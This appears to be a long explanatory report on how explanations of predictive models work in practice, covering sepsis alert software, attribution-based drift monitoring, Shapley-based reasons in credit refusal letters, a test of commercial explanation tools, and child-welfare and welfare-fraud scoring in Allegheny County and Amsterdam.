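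Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers claim larger savings, saying the system cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Those figures cover a longer period at the hospital and measure slightly different things, but the trial is better evidence because it had a comparison unit working at the same time.

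Nurses' replies to COMPOSER, by contrast, stayed steady for five months. Its warnings were rare and appeared on a chart the nurse had already opened, whereas a tired doctor had to choose to open SHAKED. The explanation button at Zhongshan has the same weakness, since doctors must choose to click it. The reader study could not measure how often they would do so on the ward, because it gave clinicians every explanation as part of the task.

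### A sepsis model at other hospitals

The best-documented example of distribution shift in hospitals involves another sepsis model, which Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that it performed much worse on their patients than Epic had stated. Part of the gap came from the choice of ground truth. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

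Sepsis models are usually judged by the probability that they score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the Epic model scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's other prediction tools also tended to do worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

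Epic's model was a regression with fixed coefficients, which people can read, but the company kept the formula proprietary. Its predictors included antibiotic orders. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so their own suspicion could raise the score. Explanations are good at exposing this kind of fault, and an accurate list of the reasons for a score would have made it obvious.

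Epic released a second version in November 2022. It is a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

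| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Probability of ranking a pair of patients correctly | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients with no reliable score before onset | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

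(The researchers left the patients in the last row out of the accuracy figures. The model needs a blood count to be reliable in the first hour, and these patients met the definition of sepsis before one was available.)

The second version beat the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's ranking score ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement doesn't prove that decision trees are better than a readable formula for this task, because Epic also changed the training data and the definition of sepsis.

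Even with local training, the four health systems would need different alert thresholds to catch 60 percent of cases. A patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert only in Michigan. The model did best where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at specialist centres, where sepsis more often begins during a long stay. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

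### Whether explanations warn of a change

An attribution for one patient depends on the model, the patient's data and the reference cases, not on what later happens to the patient. Suppose a model gives someone a high sepsis score because of a fast pulse and low blood pressure. If another hospital installs the same model unchanged, a patient there with the same data will get the same score and the same reasons, even if such patients are half as likely to have sepsis there. The reasons will look equally sensible and be equally faithful to the model at both hospitals. Heatmaps have a similar limitation, and in the chest X-ray tests their position was a weaker guide to errors than the network's confidence.

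Attributions are more useful for monitoring if engineers apply them to the model's errors. In Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, the model predicts how long a hospital procedure will take, using 2,185 features. Once a procedure is over, the software divides the squared error among them:

$$(\text{predicted duration}-\text{actual duration})^2=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

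Here $\phi_0$ is the expected error when the model has no information about the procedure. A negative $\phi_i$ means that feature $i$ reduced the error, and a positive one means that it increased the error. Plotting each $\phi_i$ over time shows when a feature stops helping.

The researchers trained the model on one year of records and simulated its use over the next three. To imitate a common data fault, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the plot for room 6 changed clearly. If, for example, the two rooms handled 4 percent of procedures and the swap raised the error there by half, the overall error would rise by only 2 percent, which ordinary variation could hide.

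The method also found two real problems that nobody had noticed. The error due to the "general anaesthesia" feature jumped temporarily because of a configuration fault in the record system. The "atrial fibrillation" feature, which records a heart-rhythm disorder, improved predictions at first but gradually began to make them worse, because new technology and staffing changes had altered how long procedures for that condition took. A doctor reading the explanation of a single prediction could not have seen this, because the model was still using the feature exactly as before.

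The San Diego team monitors COMPOSER without using explanations. Its dashboard checks whether the median of each input stays within the usual range, and every two weeks the team measures how many cases the model catches and how many alerts are correct. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a further safeguard, in which the software compares each patient with the training cases and marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" instead of giving a score. This can help with faulty data or unusual patients.

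None of these checks would reliably have caught the swapped rooms. The entry for room 6 is 0 for most procedures both before and after the swap, so its median doesn't change, and each mislabelled procedure can look normal by itself. The attribution method can therefore find a fault that these checks might miss, although a hospital could also find it by calculating the model's average error separately for each room. Attributions help most when many features overlap and engineers don't know which groups to compare.

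The method has practical limits. With 2,185 features, a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time would flag about 109 by chance at every check. It also needs the true outcome, which a hospital has as soon as a procedure ends but lenders often lack. A sepsis alert can also prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later define the patient as septic, which can help make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new Epic model went live, which suggests that this effect was small at their sites.

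### How staff use the reasons behind an alert

In interviews published in 2026, intensive-care staff were mostly untroubled by conflicting explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a prototype that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed each participant two cases based on real patient data, each with the top three reasons for the alert according to two explanation methods. In one case, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method did not list it. In the other, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

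Staff said they would examine the patient either way. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor. Several preferred the explanation that matched what they already thought about the patient. Three warned that an ambiguous reason could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said information out of context could make a decision less certain.

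Both alerts in the interviews were correct, so this was a sensible way to treat them. Staff on a ward don't know in advance whether an alert is correct, and two conflicting explanations might make them look more closely at a false alarm or doubt a real one. These interviews can't show which happens more often. None of the participants had used an AI-based alert at work, so they were predicting their own behaviour. They expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with a tool and learned how often it was right.

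Many staff wanted information they could act on. Ten of the 14 asked for trends in measurements such as breathing rate, and some saw little use in reasons such as a long hospital stay, which they already knew raises risk. Mingels and Penders (2026) found a similar preference when they reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know what to do with a result, while the experts focused on technical details and performance figures.

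An emergency physician quoted in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* described the ideal tool as one that either reinforces an existing opinion or suggests a new way of thinking. Only a tool that suggests a new way of thinking can correct a mistake. An intensive-care physician in the same study worried that doctors were already getting worse at examining patients, which would leave them less able to check an alert at the bedside. The Dutch clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

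## How lenders produce reasons for refusal

Lenders usually explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people they approved. The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given in the refusal letter, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. In a 2023 evaluation of the software that finds these reasons, some tools identified features that clearly affected the score, while others did little better than picking features at random.

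### From score to letter

US law requires the reasons to relate to factors the model actually scored, but it allows different ways of selecting the most important ones, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how large banks go about it. FinRegLab is a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, and it drew up the framework in discussions with Citibank, Fifth Third Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony. A typical procedure has five steps:

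1. Choose a reference, usually a group of approved applicants.
2. Calculate how much each feature contributed to the gap between the refused applicant's score and the reference score.
3. Add up the contributions of related features.
4. Rank the totals.
5. Translate the top four or five into the reasons in the letter.

Suppose a lender's model uses only two features and predicts these risks of default:

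| Share of available credit in use | 10 years of credit history | 1 year of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 6% |
| 80% | 9% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |

The lender refuses an applicant who uses 90 percent of their credit and has one year of history, which means a risk of 20 percent. It compares this person with an approved applicant who uses 30 percent and has ten years of history, a risk of 4 percent. Shapley values divide the gap of 16 points by averaging over the two orders in which the features can change:

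$$\text{credit use}=\tfrac12\big[(10-4)+(20-6)\big]=10$$

$$\text{short history}=\tfrac12\big[(20-10)+(6-4)\big]=6$$

High credit use is therefore the main reason. But the lender could equally have chosen an approved applicant who uses 80 percent of their credit and has ten years of history, a risk of 9 percent. The gap is now 11 points:

$$\text{credit use}=\tfrac12\big[(10-9)+(20-18)\big]=1.5$$

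$$\text{short history}=\tfrac12\big[(20-10)+(18-9)\big]=9.5$$

Short history is now the main reason by a wide margin. Both calculations are correct because they explain different gaps. With only two features, both reasons would appear in the letter. In a model with hundreds of features, a change in the ranking can remove a reason from the letter.

### Choosing the reference applicant

Lenders compare refused applicants with several kinds of reference point. Official guidance mentions applicants who only just passed and the average of all applicants, and it permits similar methods. Some lenders measure from the highest score the model can give. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes that kind of choice as common but suggests that typical values among accepted applicants would be more reasonable. Using the nearest point at which the applicant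 would have passed shows the smallest changes needed.

The average over all applicants is a poor baseline for explaining a narrow refusal. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, whose predicted chance of repaying is 0.73, just below what the lender requires. The average prediction in the data is 0.70, so her Shapley values add up to +0.03. They explain why she is slightly above average rather than why the lender turned her down.

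Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the reasons for a refusal depend on which applicants the refused person is compared with. They simulated credit records, trained a model made of decision trees, refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. One set of explanations compared each refused person with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Another used only the most similar of those applicants, the ones the model's trees most often sorted into the same final branches as the refused person. The leading reason differed between these two sets for 32 percent of refused applicants.

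Errors in the model mattered much less. Sudjianto and Burakov had written the formula that generated the defaults, so they could explain the same refusals using the true risks. The leading reason based on the true risks differed from the one based on the model in only about 7 percent of cases.

They work through one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. This person had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000. The contributions are in log odds, and the total of about 1.76 means that the odds of default were nearly six times those of the reference group:

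| Group of features | Compared with all who narrowly passed | Compared with the most similar of them |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record, such as a bankruptcy | −0.13 | 0.00 |

The broad group used 53 percent of their revolving credit on average, the same as the applicant, so credit use could not explain the gap. The similar applicants had all paid late at some point but used only 27 percent of their credit. A lender that lists only factors that raised the risk would therefore omit credit use from a letter based on the broad group but list it first in a letter based on the similar applicants.

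The broad comparison also makes the age of the credit file the second reason, although this applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov designed their example so that newer files carry less risk when credit use is high. The reason would be faithful to the model, but anyone who read "length of credit history" in a refusal letter would assume that theirs was too short.

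Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice of comparison group to the lender. Comparing applicants with others who share their main problem tends to hide that problem, but it can show what separates them from similar applicants who got a loan. The lender should choose the group before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick the one that produces the least awkward reasons.

### Grouping, wording and checking

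A large model may contain many versions of the same feature. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant whose four largest contributions all concern late card payments, on bank cards and store cards, over the last 30 days and the last 90. Without grouping, they would fill all four places in the letter. Adding up related features leaves room for other problems:

| Reason in the letter | Contributions | Total |
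|---|---|---|
| Too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Credit utilization too high | 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Lenders can add Shapley values this way because the values are shares of a single total, which is not true of every method's scores. But the choice of groups affects the ranking. If the lender combined credit utilization and unsecured balances as "too much debt", that group would total 0.3 and leave room to list another reason. A group of many minor features can also outrank one important feature.

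The wording of a reason can be wrong even if the factors are ranked correctly. Models often learn that very low credit use also carries some risk, so "credit usage too high" would be false for an applicant whose low use counted against them. Some lenders constrain the model so that increasing a feature can only help or only hurt an applicant. This makes the direction certain, but it can reduce accuracy when both very high and very low values are risky.

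To check a reason, FinRegLab suggests replacing the relevant values in the refused applicant's file with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant and running the model again. The score should improve and the reason should drop down the list of reasons. Replacing the whole group with one real person's values keeps related entries, such as debt, income and the ratio between them, consistent.

The better score is the more important result because, if nobody in the reference group has late payments, the version of SHAP that treats features as independent always gives late payments a value of zero after the swap, however the model uses them.

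This check can also raise a false alarm if the lender uses a different reference applicant from the one in the explanation. In the worked example, short history was the main reason when the reference applicant had 80 percent credit use. If the lender then runs the check with values from the applicant with 30 percent credit use, replacing credit use lowers the risk by 14 points and replacing the history lowers it by only 10, so the original ranking would look wrong.

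### A test of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports an evaluation by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. Seven vendors took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The data came from a US credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The models predicted whether someone would seriously default on any card, or go bankrupt, within two years of opening a new one.

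The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 features, and a collection of decision trees and a larger neural network on 652. They treated anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent as refused, picked 3,000 of these applicants and asked for the four features behind each refusal. Five vendors supplied answers, and the researchers added four versions of open-source SHAP and LIME.

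Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues compared the tools with a random choice of features. They tested fidelity, their word for faithfulness, in two ways. In the first test, they looked for the applicant who most resembled the refused person on the four chosen features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse this "neighbour" too. In the second, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

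| How the tool chose four features | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in risk, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, LIME was barely better than chance in the neighbour test, and improving the features it named slightly raised the risk on average. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could name a feature that had helped the applicant. In the neighbour test on the complex models, about a fifth of these tools' neighbours would have passed. A lender can therefore buy software that uses SHAP and still get poor reasons.

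On the logistic regression, LIME lowered the risk more than SHAP, but SHAP did better on the neighbour test. LIME's linear formula suits a model that is close to linear. The neighbour test is also weaker evidence of faithfulness, because four features that correlate with the score could pass it even if the model ignored them.

Blattner and colleagues measured consistency by counting how many of the four features two tools shared. Pairs of the better SHAP tools shared 2.4 on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) summarizes the project and reports that agreement on complex models improved substantially once the researchers grouped related features. The figures only partly support this. Sorting features into 14 categories by description raised the overlap from 1.8 to 2.25. Sorting them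 into just four loan types raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories many matches would happen by chance. With the same four types, the overlap between LIME tools rose from 0.3 to 2.4.

In the usability test, each tool had to propose changes that could get a refused applicant approved within a year. For the model made of decision trees, one tool succeeded for 98 percent of applicants but proposed an average of 235 changes per person. The least successful tool proposed four, which would have gotten only 7 percent of applicants approved. For the logistic regression, one tool would have gotten everyone approved with four changes, but 52 percent of these were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

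For roughly a third of applicants, none of the four reasons a tool produced for refusal appeared in its advice on how to get approved. A letter can state accurately why someone was refused without telling them how to get approved. The sample also included people far above the 10 percent limit, who may have no realistic way to qualify.

Blattner and colleagues could not test finished refusal letters because the credit bureau required them to hide many feature names from the vendors. They also did not disclose which results came from which vendor, so the study can help a lender choose a method but not a vendor.

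### Complex models or readable ones

Supporters of complex models say better predictions would let lenders approve people whom older scores misjudge. Most of the companies making this argument sell such models or the tools that explain them. Zest AI, for example, wrote in its entry for the 2023 study that its software makes lending fairer and more accurate. Sellers of readable models have a commercial interest too. FinRegLab is more independent, but JPMorgan Chase helped fund its evaluation and later helped draft its framework.

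In the evaluation, the decision-tree model had a 0.871 probability of ranking a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid, compared with 0.820 for the logistic regression. Four vendors submitted six other models, which scored between 0.844 and 0.871. One of these used only 20 features and a method its vendor had designed to be easier to interpret. The study does not report which score was its own, but even the lowest of the six was nearly halfway between the logistic regression's score and the best model's. This weakens the case for using hundreds of features, although the method was proprietary and only the vendor claimed that it was easier to interpret.

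In the worked example, a simple logistic scorecard could match the risks of 4, 10 and 6 percent without a term for the combination of high use and short history. It would then predict a risk of about 14.5 percent for the refused applicant, instead of 20 percent. If the limit were 9 percent, the lender would refuse this person with either model. This error would matter more for applicants near the limit, or if the lender used the risk to set an interest rate.

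With a readable scorecard, a lender doesn't need to choose between SHAP and LIME, because each feature's points are visible and don't depend on the order of calculation. The lender must still choose a reference point to compare the applicant with. Someone who uses 90 percent of their credit loses few points compared with a person who uses 80 percent, but many compared with one who uses 30 percent. Rudin's argument for interpretable models therefore addresses whether the reasons are faithful to the model, but not which reference point to use.

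Banks' practice has moved towards Rudin's view on one point. Some early lenders built a simpler model to imitate the complex one and took the reasons for refusal from the imitation. FinRegLab now advises against this because the imitation cannot accurately measure what matters in the original. Some banks also require developers to build a traditional model as a benchmark, much as Rudin proposed. Smaller banks that buy their models may find such checks harder, since some vendors reveal little about how the models work.

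### When the economy, the products or the model change

A model learns from loans whose outcomes the lender already knows, so it always reflects past conditions. In a recession, more borrowers default at every score, even if the model still ranks them in the right order. The lender may then approve fewer people, which can change the reasons it gives for refusal as well as its decisions.

Suppose the lender in the worked example always uses someone who only just passed as the reference. If it lowers its highest acceptable risk from 9 to 4 percent, the reference changes from the person using 80 percent of their credit to the one using 30 percent, and the main reason for refusing the same applicant changes from short history to high credit use. Measuring from the highest possible score avoids this because that score does not depend on the lender's risk limit.

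Banks often monitor incoming applications with the population stability index:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of applicants who fell into band $i$ of a feature when the developers built the model, and $a_i$ is the share now. If the share of applicants using more than 80 percent of their credit rises from 20 to 30 percent, and all other applicants form a single band, the index is about 0.05. The index would be zero if the same kinds of people applied but more of them later lost their jobs and defaulted. Some banks also watch for shifts in the reasons they give for refusal, but those reasons would not shift in this case either.

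When a model has hundreds of features, checking the index for each one can produce many alarms about inputs that barely affect the score, so some banks give more weight to the important features, which attributions can help identify. Blattner and colleagues applied a model to people from a different period and found that some tools could account for much of the change in its predictions.

Credit data can omit new loan products. Traditional scores seldom include "buy now, pay later" loans, so someone with several of them can look less indebted than they are. If the lender refuses this person for another reason, it can't mention those debts in the letter, and a faithful explanation of the model's output won't show that they were missing from its data.

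Lenders also refit their models on newer loans, which can change an applicant's reasons for refusal even if the applicant's file stays the same. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models trained on credit card data from Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features held stable positions, but those in the middle often moved. In a letter with four reasons, the third and fourth are therefore probably more likely to change than the first. The study used one dataset and one type of model, and did not tune the models.

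Larger changes to the model change more of the reasons. When Blattner and colleagues applied the better SHAP tools to their decision-tree model and their larger neural network, the two models shared only about 30 percent of their reasons for each applicant. A lender can measure the effect of an ordinary refit in advance by retraining the model on several samples of its loans and counting how many refused applicants would get different reasons. If the refit changes the reasons, someone who spends a year fixing the problems listed in one letter may receive a second letter with new ones.

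### Models that read transaction histories

Some banks and payment firms have begun to train transformers on customers' transactions. Stripe, a payments company, announced such a model for fraud detection in 2025, and Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, described its own the same year. Such a model turns each payment into a list of numbers representing details such as the amount, date and merchant. Attention then lets it combine payments that are more informative together, such as a salary and the rent that follows it.

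A refusal is harder to explain when the model's inputs are hundreds of individual payments rather than factors such as "credit use" or "short history". A letter can't list every payment. A list of those with the highest attention weights might include a salary that lowered the risk and so wasn't a reason for the refusal.

Practitioners who build neural networks for lending tend to use integrated gradients, according to FinRegLab. This method would give each payment in a transaction model a positive or negative contribution, which the lender could add up by category. For example, if an applicant's risk were 12 points above the reference, overdraft fees might account for 5 points, cash advances for 4 and everything else for 3. The refusal letter could then name the overdraft fees and cash advances.

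To check those reasons, the lender could replace the relevant payments with ones from an approved customer and run the model again. Deleting the payments instead might leave a history unlike any real customer's, the same problem that black patches caused on the MRI scans. Categories also work poorly for gradual changes. If spending slowly overtakes income, the contribution may be spread over hundreds of ordinary purchases, so that no category stands out.

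Fraud flags raise a similar difficulty. Criminals often test stolen card numbers with a rapid series of small payments, each of which looks harmless. A list of the flagged payment's features would miss the pattern, so an analyst needs to see the other payments too. It is uncertain whether showing them would help, given the results of the experiments with fraud analysts.

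## Case reports from public agencies

Call screeners at a Pennsylvania child-protection agency see a risk score with no explanation, but when a software fault produced wrong scores, they often did not follow them. Amsterdam built a welfare model whose formula people could read, but in live use it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. In both cases, the records available to staff and the model's training data seem to have mattered more than whether anyone could explain the score.

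### What Allegheny's screeners see

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool made two predictions for each child in a report: whether the county would remove the child from home, and whether someone would report the child again. It converted both into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest score in the report. If three children had scores between 4 and 17, the screener saw 17 and could not tell from the number which child or prediction it came from. A removal score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's agreement to close it without an investigation.

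For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed the county's staff. Screeners weighed the score against what they knew about the family and what they believed about the tool's weaknesses. They had to guess at the reasons behind a score, and such guesses can easily be wrong. For example, a screener who sees high scores for several large families may conclude that family size raises the score, when the scores are actually high because families with more adults have more old arrest records.

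Staff also questioned the relevance of some information the tool used. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by researchers who studied the tool, quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the family's current situation. The researchers found that staff decisions had a smaller racial disparity than the scores alone would have produced. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call that comparison purely theoretical because the county never intended to make decisions from the score alone.

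*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) analyses transcripts of discussions among caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, who mostly kept to their own judgement. They ignored mid-range risk scores and noticed very high or very low ones. When a score contradicted their decision, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or did not account for the context. These criticisms may well be right, but they can be made of almost any score, so they don't help caseworkers recognise when the score is right and their own decision is wrong.

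### When the scores were wrong

After the Allegheny tool's launch in August 2016, a database fault entered zeros for some facts about families, such as their earlier contact with the agency. As a result, some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high, though most were correct or nearly so. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the displayed scores with recalculated ones, using 27,575 records from before and after the launch.

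The tool did change decisions. Screeners sent about 45 percent of reports for investigation both before and after the launch, but among those with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, the share rose from 58 to 71 percent. They did not simply follow the number, however. These are approximate figures for reports that showed a score between 11 and 15:

| Recalculated score | Sent for investigation | Investigations that led to an open case |
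|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score on screen | almost 60% | more than 50% |
| The same or lower | 30% | 15% |

Screeners also investigated 66 percent of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that the fault had marked by mistake.

This doesn't prove that staff noticed the errors. A screener who read the family's records and paid little attention to the score would have made much the same decisions. Among reports with the highest recalculated risk, staff investigated nearly the same share whatever score was on screen, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the top range, they investigated those reports about as often as reports with a correct score.

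The study considers two ways showing reasons could have changed the outcome. A screen showing "earlier reports: 0" beside a file with five earlier reports would have exposed the fault. But staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file, and would then have missed more children at risk. Screeners at the time had learned the job without the tool, and it is uncertain whether people trained with it would check the records as carefully.

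### What the Allegheny evaluations support

The county commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University. The first had mixed results, and one measure of accuracy may have fallen slightly, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises the second, which compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool existed with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. The county had updated the tool and the pandemic had begun by the later period, so the evaluators used a comparison group of abuse reports that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score.

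This group prevented at least one mistake. After the tool was introduced, the share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20 percent, but it fell by 18 percent in the comparison group too, so other policy changes probably caused most of the drop. The evidence on repeat reports is more favourable, since they became less common where staff used the tool and more common in the comparison group. Removals from home fell significantly where staff used the tool, but they also fell in the comparison group, though less and not significantly, so this is weak evidence that the tool caused the drop.

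Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced racial disparities. Before they had the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. For both groups, staff made fewer wrong decisions to investigate and fewer wrong decisions not to. However, the researchers judged decisions by whether the child was later removed, so a decision to close a report would usually count as correct if nobody reported the child again, even if the child was being neglected.

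Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. Their findings still deserve weight, because the study compares the same county before and after the change, and the removal results also held when checked against the comparison group. The improvements were concentrated among high-risk reports, which are investigated by default. That default may have contributed more than the score itself, so a county that adopted the score without the default might not get the same result.

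Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, in which giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Because the trial was randomised and used hospital records, it is stronger evidence that a score can help. Neither this trial nor the Allegheny evaluations show whether giving reasons with a score would work better than giving the score alone.

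Allegheny County was still using its family screening tool in October 2026, according to the county Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The Associated Press has reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam designed "Smart Check" to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a job that caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a larger share of them.

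Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's model, Smart Check, as an explainable boosting machine. It has a readable curve for each feature, like the pneumonia model that revealed the asthma rule. Smart Check used 15 features and flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them.

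Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city's data-protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also consulted a 15-member council of benefit recipients and advocates, which opposed it. The council's objections led the city to drop age and several other features, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether. The council wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate.

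### Four measures of fairness

The city tested the model for bias before it affected anyone. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

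The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

That choice had a cost elsewhere, because the measures are linked:

$$\text{flags that were wrong}=\frac{\text{wrongly flagged}}{\text{flagged}}$$

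Suppose the city had brought the second measure to 14 percent for both groups while still flagging 35 percent of Dutch and 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants. Then 40 percent of the flags against Dutch applicants would have been wrong, but only 26 percent of those against non-Dutch applicants. A readable formula cannot remove this conflict, so the city had to decide which kind of unfairness mattered most.

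To correct the bias, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants with real problems in their files and more to those without, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap between the two groups. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

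The city took the unusual step of testing its caseworkers for bias too. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

### The live pilot

In 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones.

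The excess of flags has a likely explanation. The developers had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which they had labelled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Suppose that half the training cases and 7 percent of new applications really deserved investigation, and that the two groups otherwise looked alike. For an applicant exactly at the limit of 0.56, Bayes' rule gives odds of

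$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

or a probability of about 9 percent instead of 56. The model would therefore flag many people with little reason. The city could have fixed this by raising the limit, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but a higher limit would not necessarily have removed the bias.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The correction relied on how features correlated with nationality in the old files, so it could overshoot if new applicants differed. Investigators also decided which flags were wrong, and their judgments may have varied between groups. Chance could also explain the reversal. In a pilot with 800 men and 800 women, a 22 percent relative difference could easily be random if the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if it wrongly flagged 30 percent of them.

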